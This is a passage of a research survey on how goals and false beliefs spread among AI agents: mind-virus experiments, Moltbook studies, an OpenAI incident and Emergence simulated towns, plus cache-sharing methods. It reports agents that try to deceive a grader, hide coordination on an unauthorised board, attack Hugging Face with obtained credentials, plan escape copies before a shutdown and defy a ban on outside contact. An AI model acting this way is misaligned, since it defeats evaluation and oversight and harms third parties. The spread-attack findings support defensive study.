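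The researchers had limited success only when they combined persuasion with conventional malware that rewrote the agent's files directly. This version spread from one agent to the next about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and 5% with GPT-5.4, and didn't work with Haiku. Agents still had to be persuaded to run the malware, but they didn't have to agree to adopt the goal or remember it correctly.

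One feature of the simulation may have made it harder for goals to spread than on a real forum. Returning agents sometimes recognised the same few names and may have seen no point in posting again. The researchers still expect spread to be harder overall on a real network, and their rough search of Moltbook posts found no clear case of sustained spread between agents.

### How serious the risk is

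Mind viruses pose a real but currently limited risk, according to the study. Seeds take considerable effort to find and often fail with other models or in other settings. Attackers also have easier options. Agents in a coding team usually share a computer, so taking over one may be enough, and on a forum an attacker can flood the site with posts. Harmful goals must also get past developers' existing safeguards against jailbreaks.

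Later work weakens the argument about effort. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (September 2026) tested personal assistants that never talk to one another but read documents written by other people's assistants. The researchers prepared one general text for each model and reused it with goals it had not been designed for, whereas Papadopoulos and colleagues ran a separate search for each goal. In larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer model, the attack reached 60% to 80% of the assistants and spread up to eight hops.

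Those results depended on an outside service, run by the attacker, that restored the text along the way. Without that service, the assistants summarised, reworded or left out parts of the text, and it degraded each time it was passed on, much as the ideologies did in the chain. Companies can prevent this restoration by strictly limiting which outside services their assistants may contact.

The risk could also grow as companies give agents more specialised roles. If only one agent can approve payments, and outsiders can reach it only through two or three others, an attacker would need a goal that those agents pass on to it. Agents that run for longer would also have more time to spread a goal than the agents in the chain, which had ten turns.

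Removing these goals could be harder than preventing them. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that once many agents have adopted a goal, operators would have to reset most of them at about the same time, or the remaining ones could persuade the others again. Removing the agent that started it wouldn't be enough. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, ForesightSafety-TIDE, in which false testimony could persist among honest agents after the agent that had deceived them left. A reset would also have to cover the agents' files, because these goals survived in the chain even after the agents' contexts were cleared.

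## An open network of agents: what was measured on Moltbook

Moltbook, the forum that *Mind Viruses* imitated, has many thousands of agents, and no experimenter controls it. The entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched it on 28 January 2026, and Meta bought it on 10 March. Its rules allow only AI agents to post, comment and vote, but people can read it. It has the largest public record of agents reading one another's text, though it is often unclear from the record who or what wrote a post.

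### How agents take part

Most of the agents run on OpenClaw. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) describes how they reach the site. The owner installs a file with instructions for the agent to add Moltbook to its recurring tasks. The agent then regularly downloads a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through the steps. Moltbook shortened the interval between downloads from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February. Each time, the agent looks at recent posts, may comment on one or write its own, and then returns to its other work. It can post in thousands of communities called submolts, which are meant for topics such as philosophy or cryptocurrency.

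By June the site claimed 2.9 million registered agents, but people had verified only about 207,000 of them as theirs. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) counted even fewer agents, 174,458, that posted or commented between January and March. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.7% of agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped posting and commenting more than two days before the end of their 40-day study period.

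### Who wrote the posts

A person can influence a post by giving an agent a character, by telling it what to write, or by posting under its name. According to *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), anyone with an API key, the password that programs use to reach the site, could post as an agent. In February, Moltbook added a puzzle that language models solve faster than people, but a person could have a model solve the puzzle and still write the post themselves.

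Some accounts may not have been agents in the usual sense. The busiest account that Zerhoudi and colleagues examined took 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. That is too fast for a language model to read each post and compose an answer, so a script probably sent prepared text.

It is also unclear how many people were behind the agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues matched agents to 106,916 accounts on X and found that almost every account controlled one agent. They concluded that no one was running large groups of agents. But 71% of the X accounts had a default picture and no description, and one person can open many such accounts. The security firm Wiz, which found an exposed key to Moltbook's database in February, reported 1.5 million registered agents but only 17,000 owners.

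Human involvement could distort measurements of influence in either direction. Agents will seem to ignore one another if their owners choose their topics, and will seem to persuade one another if many owners tell them to join the same trend. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) concludes that public posts alone aren't enough to establish how much the agents decided for themselves.

### The religion and other apparent shared beliefs

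Early reports described agents that claimed to be conscious, conspired against humans and invented a religion. *The Moltbook Illusion* reports that Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. The paper also analysed the timing of posts and found that people had started many of the viral episodes.

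Researchers can't tell from the posts about the religion whether an agent or its owner came up with it. Other agents may have joined in because invented faiths and playful role-play are common in the text they were trained on. To show that agents converted one another, researchers would at least need to know what the owners had asked their agents to do.

A better-documented case of mass behaviour is mbc-20, a system for creating tokens through posts in a fixed format. On 9 February, agents published 356,389 of these posts, or 96% of all posts that day. An owner hoping to profit could have had an agent or a script repeat the format, so this uniformity doesn't require a shared belief.

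### Measuring influence in the first two weeks

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, looked for lasting effects of contact between agents. They used 290,251 posts and 1.84 million comments from Moltbook's launch to 8 February, and assumed that no humans took part. They compared posts by the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

Li, Li and Zhou first tested whether the forum's content converged. The average embedding of one day's posts soon became almost identical to the next day's, but individual posts stayed quite different from one another. Each post's similarity to its ten nearest neighbours rose for about three days and then levelled off. New phrases kept appearing and old ones dropping out. They describe this as a stable centre with lasting diversity around it.

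The stable centre may be largely a result of averaging. Suppose every embedding has length 1, two days have the same mix of topics, and two random posts have an average similarity of *s*. With *N* posts per day, the similarity between the two daily averages is about:

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*)

If *s* is 0.1, the similarity between daily averages is 0.53 with ten posts a day and 0.999 with 10,000. The averages would therefore have become more alike as the forum grew, even if no agent had influenced another. The diversity of individual posts is the more informative result.

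The researchers then took each agent with at least ten posts and compared the first half of its posts with the second half. Most agents changed only modestly, in no common direction, and were as likely to move away from the forum's average as towards it.

To test whether votes influenced agents, the researchers split each agent's posts into blocks of, for example, ten. They checked whether each block was closer to the three highest-scoring posts in the previous block and further from the three lowest-scoring ones. The result was about the same when they shuffled the scores at random. But many posts may have had nearly equal scores, which would make any response hard to detect. In the larger dataset of Zerhoudi and colleagues, 53.9% of posts had no upvotes.

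Another test compared about 20 of an agent's posts from before it commented on someone else's post with about 20 from after. On average, the later posts were no closer to the post it had commented on than the earlier ones. The result was much the same when random posts from the same day were used in place of that post. A full comparison needed about 40 posts from an agent, but the average author had written between seven and eight, so the test mostly covered unusually busy accounts.

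These tests would also miss some changes of belief. Embeddings mainly capture what a text is about, so "the server is safe" and "the server is not safe" can have similar embeddings. If an agent changed its mind but kept writing about the same subject, its embeddings would barely change. The results are therefore better evidence that agents didn't adopt one another's subjects and style than that they didn't adopt one another's claims.

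### No lasting leaders, and few shared reference points

Li, Li and Zhou also built a daily network of who commented on whom and ranked agents by PageRank, which scores an agent higher when agents that get a lot of attention comment on it. The top agents' share of the total score fell sharply after the first few days. Fewer than ten agents stood far above the rest on any day, and their identities changed from day to day. More than 23,000 agents were active on the busiest day, so the lack of lasting leaders wasn't due to low participation.

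To test whether agents recognised the same accounts or posts as important, Li, Li and Zhou published 45 posts asking for recommendations. Only 15 received comments, a much lower share than the 81% of posts with comments in their own dataset. Comments on five of the 15 named a user or post, and only one post drew valid references, which differed from one another. They conclude that the agents had no consensus about who or what was influential. With so few answers, the test can't rule out that agents had common reference points but didn't respond.

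### Evidence of local norms

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found more signs of conformity. They combined ten public datasets covering 148,335 agents and about a million posts up to 28 February. They grouped similar posts within each of 189 communities and had a language model judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a recognisable convention. In 130 communities (69%), at least one group did.

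These recurring patterns may come from a shared source, such as a common model or common instructions, rather than from agents influencing one another. Nearly a third of all post titles appeared at least three times, so copied or automated posts may account for some of the patterns.

Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments made up to 9 March and found little topical focus within communities. In 92.5% of the 863 communities with enough posts to analyse, nearly every topic appeared in similar proportions, and the chess community covered almost every topic except chess. This result is compatible with a community having a standard way of writing posts.

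Agents also objected to each other's behaviour. Outside the cryptocurrency communities, Feng, Huang and colleagues found 886 posts about the flood of mbc-20 tokens, 305 of which complained about it. They regard the complaints as enforcement of norms, but Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of enforcement, partly because agents almost never downvoted anything. There were almost 600,000 token posts, and nothing suggests that the complaints stopped them. After Moltbook told agents on 14 February not to promote cryptocurrency in its main community, the daily number of such posts there fell by 83%, though this was partly because agents were posting less overall.

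The two studies of votes also seem to conflict. Feng, Huang and colleagues compared agents' posts with the personas in their profiles, and found that 71% of 9,214 agents moved further from their persona after their most upvoted post. They interpret this as drift caused by social reward. But posts also generally drifted from personas over time, and the study included no comparison with agents that had received no reward. Some agents may simply have started to post tokens. The shuffled scores in Li, Li and Zhou's test are a better control, although that test measured whether agents moved towards their popular posts rather than away from their personas.

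The studies largely agree that agents on Moltbook rarely held back-and-forth conversations. In each dataset, only about 3% of the links between agents went both ways, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that in 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply, and that 91.4% of authors never commented under their own posts. A classifier detected no argumentative connection between 64.6% of comments and the posts they answered.

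### Do agents adapt to a community or choose one that suits them?

Members of a community can become more alike without influencing one another if similar agents join and dissimilar ones leave. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 42 active communities, using an archive of 179,062 agents that runs to 6 May. The archive has 1.7 million comments, far fewer than Zerhoudi and colleagues collected in 40 days, so it must be missing many comments.

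Posts became significantly more alike in 12 of the communities and less alike in eight. Agents active in at least ten different weeks had the most time to adapt gradually, but they didn't significantly converge in any of the communities that had converged overall. Agents close to their community's average did stay slightly longer, at 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4.

Newcomers' first posts had an average similarity of 0.47 to their chosen community and 0.34 to another picked at random. Li, Han and colleagues infer that agents choose communities that already suit them. But an agent may have read the community's posts just before writing its own, so the similarity could be a short-lived effect of having those posts in its context. Or the agents may just have been writing about the community's topic. The data are better evidence that agents did not adapt slowly to their communities than that they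 chose communities that suited them.

*Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (August 2026) compared Moltbook with Reddit. It found that Moltbook's communities were less distinct from one another than Reddit's, and that the link between a community and its content weakened over time. This partly conflicts with the finding by Li, Han and colleagues that vocabularies grew further apart in 816 of 861 pairs of communities. Their study compared words rather than meaning, and excluded the huge general community and all the small ones, which may explain the difference. The comparison with Reddit also confirmed that exchanges on Moltbook were mostly one-way.

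### Why agents had so little influence on one another

One likely reason agents responded weakly to feedback is that they often didn't read the replies to their posts. Their checklist had no step for checking replies until about 1 March, so they may have missed the feedback rather than resisted it. The new checklist made replies the first priority, but the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change, too few to show whether the new step would lead authors to take part more often.

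The researchers used six changes to Moltbook's instructions as natural experiments. New agents took 88% fewer actions on their first day after Moltbook limited how much they could do. Daily posts fell by 48% after a new checklist told agents not to post merely because time had passed. The researchers conclude that agents follow limits and explicit steps but ignore general advice. Several changes happened together, and no group of agents went without them, so the size of each effect is uncertain. The results suggest that the platform's instructions affected how much agents posted, but they are not evidence that fixed instructions made agents harder to persuade.

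Li, Li and Zhou suggest that each agent's model or initial prompt determined what it wrote, and they attribute the lack of consensus to the absence of a shared memory. They tested neither idea. The studies also disagree about whether individual agents remember past visits. Li, Li and Zhou list memory as a feature of Moltbook's agents, while Zerhoudi and colleagues say that nothing persists between sessions. OpenClaw agents can keep memory files, so whether an agent remembers may depend on how its owner set it up. Researchers could test the effect of memory by comparing agents that save what they read on Moltbook with otherwise identical agents that don't.

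Distrust of strangers may also matter, as it did in *Mind Viruses* when agents were told they were on a social network. Feng, Huang and colleagues cite an analysis by Manik and Wang, which found that Moltbook posts urging readers to act were more likely to draw warnings about unsafe behaviour. But an agent that warns others about one post can still believe another, and none of these studies measured whether agents trusted strangers less than agents they had met before.

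## False beliefs held by whole groups: the OpenAI agents of July 2026 and the Emergence simulation

Agents on Moltbook seldom built on one another's posts, but in July 2026 agents at OpenAI did so for several days on a message board the company had never meant them to have. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents wrote and read there. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. OpenAI gave them the board's contents and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' written reasoning.

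### How the board filled up

On 7 July OpenAI began running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't allow a break-in. Agents stuck on impossible tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some noticed traces of other agents.

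Late on 8 July, one of the agents, which called itself PHASEONE10841, posted a request for ideas where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, and after six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

The number of participants doubled almost six times in the first three hours, then rose by less than half in the next three. A rumour that each hearer passes to one more agent would grow more evenly. These agents found the board by searching in the same place, so nobody had to recruit them. Much of the later growth came when OpenAI launched new sets of agents on 10 and 11 July. Most of the agents in the test never used the board.

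### A check that the agents expected

Within hours of the first message, the group had worked out how to produce the answer the grader wanted for any task. But the agents had also read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded from it that the grader would check the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had not used the specified flaw. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. If so, the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answer they already had.

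Instead, from the evening of 9 July until 11 July, the agents used the board mostly to try to deceive the grader. This led them to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find records of how the grading worked. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined the attack.

New arrivals got the belief from agents that were already there. About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as PHASEONE10841, but a much larger budget, asked for its notes. PHASEONE10841 sent a file of findings and said that the group knew the answer but faced a strict grader. According to the investigators' paraphrase of its reasoning, the newcomer thought it didn't need to check a certain piece of source code because someone had already inspected it. It then organised hundreds of agents to work on the problem.

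The agents also passed on the belief through their vocabulary. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the answer, because they expected the grader to find the answer in its record and disqualify it. Some warned newcomers not to look at the answer. A newcomer that followed this warning was acting on the belief even if it had not read the paper.

Recruiters used the same word to find volunteers for experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One told an agent that it had no score to lose because it was poisoned, but that its findings could save hundreds of others. Several agents crashed or ended their own runs in these experiments.

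### Assignments and house rules

On 9 July, the newcomer with the large budget sent roughly 20% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell to about 5% by 11 July, as other coordinators became more active. Agents that accepted an assignment often divided it and passed parts to others. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. An assignment could spread the effects of the belief about the grader without stating it, since an agent could spend days on a task whose only purpose was to get past the supposed check.

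With so many agents using the same files, rules emerged. A file could have an "owner", and agents used HOLD to ask others to leave something alone and VETO to block a proposal. In one team, only agent B was supposed to replace a certain file. When the file disappeared and B didn't respond, agent D weighed breaking the rule against leaving the file missing. It looked up how long another agent had waited in a similar case and announced a countdown. After receiving no veto, D put back a copy, and B later thanked it.

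Other agents followed the rules only in form. One announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for a veto and went ahead when none came. Another had obtained credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that the board had issued no HOLD against using them elsewhere, so it was free to see what they gave access to. It looked to the other agents for permission, which they had no authority to give.

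On 13 July, after one agent accidentally posted under another's name, agents began signing important messages cryptographically. At least 19 published keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. At least one agent acted on a signed message without verifying the signature. Signatures could expose an impostor, but they couldn't stop the false belief about the grader, because it came from sincere agents.

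### Shared origin or messages?

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on one unreleased OpenAI model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. They had the same kind of task, and many had the same paper to read. Their instructions warned that any approach other than using the specified flaw would fail. Each agent could therefore have come to expect the check without hearing about it from anyone, and the coordinator might have expected it even without its predecessor's file.

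Comparing these agents with others that worked on the same tasks but never found the board could settle how much the messages contributed to the belief. There were many such agents, but Wijk and colleagues analysed only those that used the board. The transcripts might offer a second test, because many agents worked for some time before finding the board. If most of them already expected the check by then, the messages did little to spread the belief, though they may still have sustained it.

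The board arose in large part from the agents' shared origin. Agents had used an earlier board in June, and OpenAI erased it on 6 July by switching to a fresh copy of the software that held it. The agents launched the next day had no old messages to read, yet some were communicating again within a day. PHASEONE10841 started its own board without knowing about theirs. OpenAI researchers told the investigators that these models had tended to create unauthorised boards since at least May. Erasing the messages removed the influence of earlier agents but did not change whatever in the models or their situation led them to build boards.

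Personal mailboxes, where agents could leave messages for one particular agent, were sometimes invented independently and sometimes copied. One agent announced a mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody wrote to it. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first, came up with the same idea because the main list had become too long. A different agent later inspected an existing mailbox and copied its design. Someone who only counted the mailboxes at the end would have assumed they were all copies.

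PHASEONE10841 made the opposite mistake. Its message seems to have prompted other agents to begin posting, but the agent concluded that many had discovered messaging at the same moment.

The attack is much better evidence of influence. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way into part of Hugging Face's systems, and another confirmed that it worked and reported this on the board. At that point, about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack. Within hours, hundreds had dropped other projects. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in, though some perhaps only briefly. They had different tasks and had started at different times. A shared tendency could explain why they were all willing to join, but not why they changed projects on the same day.

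That willingness may come from training. One researcher noted that the agents had learned to collaborate with other agents in certain situations, so they may have treated requests on the board as instructions. The agents often recognised in their reasoning that the attack was wrong and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help agents they called peers.

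### How reliable the reconstruction is

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and the investigators had only six days on OpenAI's premises, so they gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. They checked what they could by hand. These analysis agents made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One reviewed a deceptive act and suggested that an earlier report had overstated the concern, since the other agents on the board had approved the act. Wijk and colleagues warn that their account may make the group look better coordinated than it was. They also can't rule out that the analysis agents deliberately misled them.

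OpenAI chose the dates and agreed on the questions in advance, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. Their data are missing some messages that agents exchanged elsewhere and part of what many agents did. These problems are less likely to have distorted the main figures, such as the number of participants, than the descriptions of what agents thought.

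### Why nobody corrected the belief

The agents had little chance of finding out they were wrong. Submitting an answer would have tested the belief, but it also ended the agent's run, so the agent couldn't tell the others its score. Some agents arranged for evidence about their grading to reach the board after they had finished, but the first reports contained almost no information about how the grading worked. Collecting this evidence could also spoil an agent's result. The agent that had proposed the idea cancelled its attempt minutes before submitting because it decided the benefit was too small for the risk.

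The coordinator had hopes for the Hugging Face attack because it thought that Hugging Face's computers might also be running the programs that the agents had to break into. It asked other agents to look for a connection and to report negative results too. They found no connection, and the coordinator seems to have lost interest in the attack, though its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may just have stopped. Agents could test this idea while they were still running, and the result could reach the coordinator.

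Correcting the agents' belief about the grader wouldn't have made them honest, because they would have learned that an answer they hadn't earned would pass. The correction might have removed the main reason for the attack, but perhaps not every reason. PHASEONE10841 had first asked for Hugging Face credentials to reach a dataset it thought might be useful, and some agents might have pursued that anyway.

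The group still held its beliefs when it stopped. Early on 12 July many agents' runs ended at once, for reasons the investigators don't know, and none of the attack's eleven main coordinators remained. Hugging Face shut out the other agents on 13 July. Their messages stayed on the board, which a later set of agents found, and those agents took up the practice of signing. Stopping the agents without clearing the board would therefore leave their beliefs for the next group to read.

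### A false memo in simulated towns

In Emergence World 2, some agents discovered that a shared belief was false. The New York company Emergence AI released the results on 15 September 2026. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) presents the platform behind them as a way to study agents over weeks, since most tests last minutes or hours. According to Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026), the company set up eight simulated towns of ten agents each. Seven towns used a single model each, and the eighth mixed models. The agents could talk, vote, run code and read real daily news.

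On the tenth day, the researchers sent a memo in the town hall's name claiming that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI, including the town and everyone in it. The memo reached all the agents at the same time, Inc. Russia reports. The experiment therefore can't measure how fast a false claim travels from agent to agent.

The towns' slang is better evidence of spread. Qubit reports that in every town a single agent began using a phrase and the others adopted it within a few days. In the Mistral town, "the ledger remembers who" became a reminder that an agent's past actions would have consequences. Emergence's executive chairman, Satya Nitta, described the same process to the *Guardian* and said that nobody had asked the agents to invent a language, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агенты во время эксперимента придумали собственные «сюрреалистические диалекты» для общения*.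 The Mistral phrase appeared 4,927 times, but that total doesn't show how many agents used it.

Only seven towns received the memo, because all ten agents in the Grok town had run out of energy by the fourth day. Agents in all seven acted on the claim without first checking it. Constitutional amendments needed the votes of at least 70% of the living agents. The Gemini town passed its first amendment 78 minutes after the memo arrived and five more over the following days. It also voted unanimously to dissolve its bank.

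The Gemini agents also imagined a parallel world they could copy themselves to before the shutdown, and agreed to move there together at 8 p.m. No such world existed, and they never tried to build one. The memo gave them a shared fear, but they came up with the escape plan in their own discussion. Agents in the AI Village had also spent hours looking for a mailing list that one of them had made up.

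### What happened to the corrections

In the DeepSeek town, agents investigated and published a rebuttal 2 hours and 45 minutes after the memo. The Claude town took two days. Gemini's 78 minutes isn't directly comparable, because it is the time the town took to act rather than to find the truth. Emergence ran each town only once and warns that the results don't show how often such effects occur, so the difference between DeepSeek and Claude could be chance.

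The early rebuttal had a limited effect. In the next five days, DeepSeek agents treated the shutdown as a real threat in more than 500 queries. Of these, 56 came from the agent that had posted the rebuttal, so by this measure it repeated the error about as often as the town's nine other agents did on average.

The false belief persisted in the DeepSeek town, but the 500 queries were probably a small share of the town's activity. Inc. Russia reports over 850,000 calls to the models in the whole experiment, an average of about 7,000 per town per day. If each query was one such call, the 500 made up between 1% and 2% of the town's activity in those five days.

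One reason may be that the rebuttal didn't quite contradict the memo. By Qubit's account, the agents established that no shutdown law had passed, but according to the memo, lawmakers were only preparing to act, so an agent could accept both. The agents also kept records of past events, and notes from the first hours may have revived the threat. It may also have mattered that the memo reached everyone under an official name, while the rebuttal came from a fellow resident. The experiment didn't separate these explanations. It still goes further than Banerjee and Moghaddas's simulation, in which a consensus outlived its promoters but no agent received evidence against it.

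An earlier attack on the towns makes it more plausible that stored text played a role. From the fourth day, the researchers sent messages that promised free money and tried to get agents to run harmful code. In all seven remaining towns, agents recognised the attack and warned the others. Some agents still followed the instructions, and three Mistral agents saved the harmful code in their long-term notes as valuable documentation. A Gemini agent identified the attack within minutes but later copied the attacker's style to get money out of its neighbours. None of the towns removed the harmful text, and 46 hours after the attack had ended, another Gemini agent found the attacker's link in an old message and tried it again.

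A correction that only adds a true statement leaves the false one where agents will read it again. Marking or deleting the original memo and the notes that rely on it might work better, though the company did not test this. Emergence concludes that protection should come from the software around the agents instead of from their judgement. Qubit points out that Emergence sells services built on this idea, but also that the data are public, so others can check the findings.

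Facts help even less when a group has organised itself around a goal. Agents in the Claude town decided they needed to contact people outside the simulation, divided up the work and received replies from four real people. According to Inc. Russia, they kept this goal through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in the system prompt. When the researchers finally cut off contact, the agents decided that further work was pointless and took a joint vow of silence. Their messages to one another fell by about 81%, although they had instructions to keep working.

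## Exchange without text: shared weights and internal states

The agents on OpenAI's board and in the Emergence towns exchanged text, which people could read afterwards. Models can also exchange numbers, by copying their weights or the intermediate values they compute while processing text. This can be much faster than writing, but it works only if the numbers have the same meaning in both models or if someone has trained a translator between them.

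### Copies that average what they learn

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made the best-known argument that machines could share knowledge far better than people. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) points out that one brain can't copy its connections into another, so a pupil has to learn by imitating a teacher, which he calls "a slow and painful process". But identical digital models can each train on different data and then average the changes to their weights. He thinks this is why chatbots such as GPT-4 can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

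Developers use this kind of sharing when they train a model on many machines at once. Suppose *K* copies start with the same weights θ. Each copy works through its own batch of data and calculates a gradient *gₖ*, which lists how its error would change if each weight rose slightly. Software averages the gradients and applies the same update to every copy, with a learning rate of η:

θ(new) = θ − η × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g_K*)/*K*

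If one copy's data would raise a weight by 0.04 and another's would lower it by 0.01, both copies apply the average and raise it by 0.015. When the batches are the same size, the average gradient equals the gradient of the average error over all the data. The group therefore takes the same step that a single copy would take after processing every batch. Sharing gradients makes learning faster, but one copy could learn the same things from the same data in more time.

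Averaging models' weights depends on each weight doing the same job in every copy. Suppose two separately trained networks each have one unit that detects cats and one that detects dogs, but in the opposite order. Both networks work, but averaging them position by position gives two units that each respond half to cats and half to dogs. Subliminal learning is strongest between models with the same starting weights for a related reason.

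Hinton's argument also doesn't apply to ordinary conversations between deployed agents. What an agent learns from a user stays in its context, so there is no weight change to average unless the developer trains on the conversation.

In the abstract for the University of Bristol's *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*, Hinton makes the stronger claim that averaging weights makes copies "millions of times more efficient than us at sharing information". This is an estimate rather than a measurement. He says in CEOInterviews' interview excerpt *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage* that copies with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits. That is the amount of data exchanged, and the copies may learn far less from it.

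### How much each channel can carry

Besides weights, models can exchange the internal state they build up while reading. At each layer, a model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To produce the next token, it forms a query, compares the query with the keys of all earlier tokens, and mixes their values according to how well the keys match. Software stores the keys and values in a key-value cache (KV cache) so that the model doesn't have to compute them again.

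This example uses a model with 8 billion weights, a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and 32 layers. Each layer has 8 key-value heads, which are parallel sets of keys and values, and each key and each value has 128 numbers. A token is one choice from the vocabulary, so it carries at most log₂ 128,256 bits, or just under 17. The state the model stores for each token contains 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 65,536 numbers. At 16 bits each, they take up 128 KiB, or about a million bits. The table gives the time needed to send each item over a 10-gigabit-per-second link.

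| Item | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Text of 1,000 tokens | at most 2.1 kB | 0.002 milliseconds |
| KV cache for one token | 128 KiB | 0.1 milliseconds |
| KV cache for 1,000 tokens | 131 MB | 0.1 seconds |
| All the weights, at 16 bits each | 16 GB | 13 seconds |

Text takes the least time to send, but a model must first generate it one token at a time. Copies that share gradients need to exchange roughly the amount of data shown in the last row after every training step, so they usually run in one data centre, where the links are much faster.

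Internal states can be much larger than text without containing more knowledge, so comparing their sizes can mislead. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of eighteen methods, gives about 15 bits for a token and more than 40,000 for a hidden state, the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token. A model computes its cache from its weights and its context, so an identical copy that receives the full text can rebuild the same cache. The cache of a 1,000-token report therefore contains no facts that the copy couldn't get from the 2 kB of text. Sending the cache saves the receiver the work of processing the text.

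A cache can carry more than the text when the sender and receiver are different models, because the cache also depends on what the sender has learned. If the sender has learned that a drug named in the report is dangerous for children, that knowledge may affect the numbers it computes for the drug's name, even if the report doesn't mention children.

### Passing a cache between copies

*Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (Zou, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes LatentMAS, a team of agents that exchange caches instead of messages. In one version, copies of a model act in turn as planner, critic, refiner and solver. The planner reads the question and its instructions, then feeds the hidden state from its last layer back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. A fixed matrix first adjusts the hidden state to resemble an ordinary input. After up to 80 of these steps, called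 latent thoughts, software places a copy of the planner's whole cache in front of the critic's.

The critic can now attend to the planner's instructions, the question and the latent thoughts as if it had processed them itself. It adds its own latent thoughts and passes everything on. Only the solver writes an answer in words. The method needs no training, but the agents have to use the same model.

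Zou and colleagues tested it on nine benchmarks in mathematics, science, common sense and programming, with Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion weights. Their headline gain in accuracy, an average of 14.6%, is relative to a single model. The gain over a team with the same roles that exchanged text was 2.8%, or 4.6% in a second version where a summarizer combines the work of specialists. Some results were slightly worse than with text. The smallest model, for example, scored 88.2% on school mathematics with caches and 89.8% with text.

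The savings were much larger. LatentMAS produced 70.8% fewer tokens than the text team in the first version and 83.7% fewer in the second, and ran about four times as fast in both. It was still often slower than a single model. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the 8-billion-weight model took 421 seconds alone, 688 with LatentMAS and 2,808 in the text team.

Zou and colleagues also prove that passing the cache loses no information. Their proof relies on the receiver being able to compute the same keys and values from the same inputs, so the cache adds no new facts for an identical model. A separate theorem implies that a latent thought can be up to 377 times as efficient as text in the 8-billion-weight model. It assumes that each of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions can independently represent a concept as present, absent or reversed. The 377 figure is therefore a theoretical limit,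 which the experiments didn't measure.

### Translating between different models

Different models arrange their internal states differently, so one model can't use another's cache without translation. In *Cache-to-Cache*, Fu, Min and colleagues (2025) trained a separate "fuser" network to translate between a "sharer" model and a "receiver". Both models first read the same question. Software matches their tokens, since the models may divide the text differently, and pairs their layers, starting from the last. At each layer, the fuser combines the two caches and adds the result to the receiver's own cache. A trained gate can switch off this addition at layers where it doesn't help. The receiver then answers using the combined cache.

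Training used 500,000 examples and changed only the fuser. With Qwen3-0.6B as the receiver and Qwen2.5-0.5B as the sharer, the fuser had 478 million weights, almost as many as the receiver. With the fuser, average accuracy on four multiple-choice tests was 48.0%, compared with 37.0% for the receiver alone, 41.6% for the sharer alone and 42.6% when the sharer passed text to the receiver. With two other sharers, the gains over text were 4.2 and 3.1 percentage points.

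The method was between 1.5 and 14 times as fast as text, depending on the sharer. In one test with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the text exchange took 1,596 milliseconds, including 1,312 for the sharer to write 80 tokens. The cache exchange took 445 milliseconds, including 90 to fuse the caches.

But the text in this comparison was weak, because the prompt limited the sharer to one sentence describing the most important background knowledge and did not allow it to give the answer. A sharer that could write out its reasoning and conclusion might have helped the receiver more, though it would have taken longer.

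Most of the gain also can't have come from knowledge that only the other model had. When Fu and colleagues connected two copies of the receiver with a fuser, average accuracy was 46.4%, and replacing one copy with a different model added only 1.5 points. The cache exchange did contribute something beyond ordinary training, since fine-tuning the receiver alone gave 41.5%.

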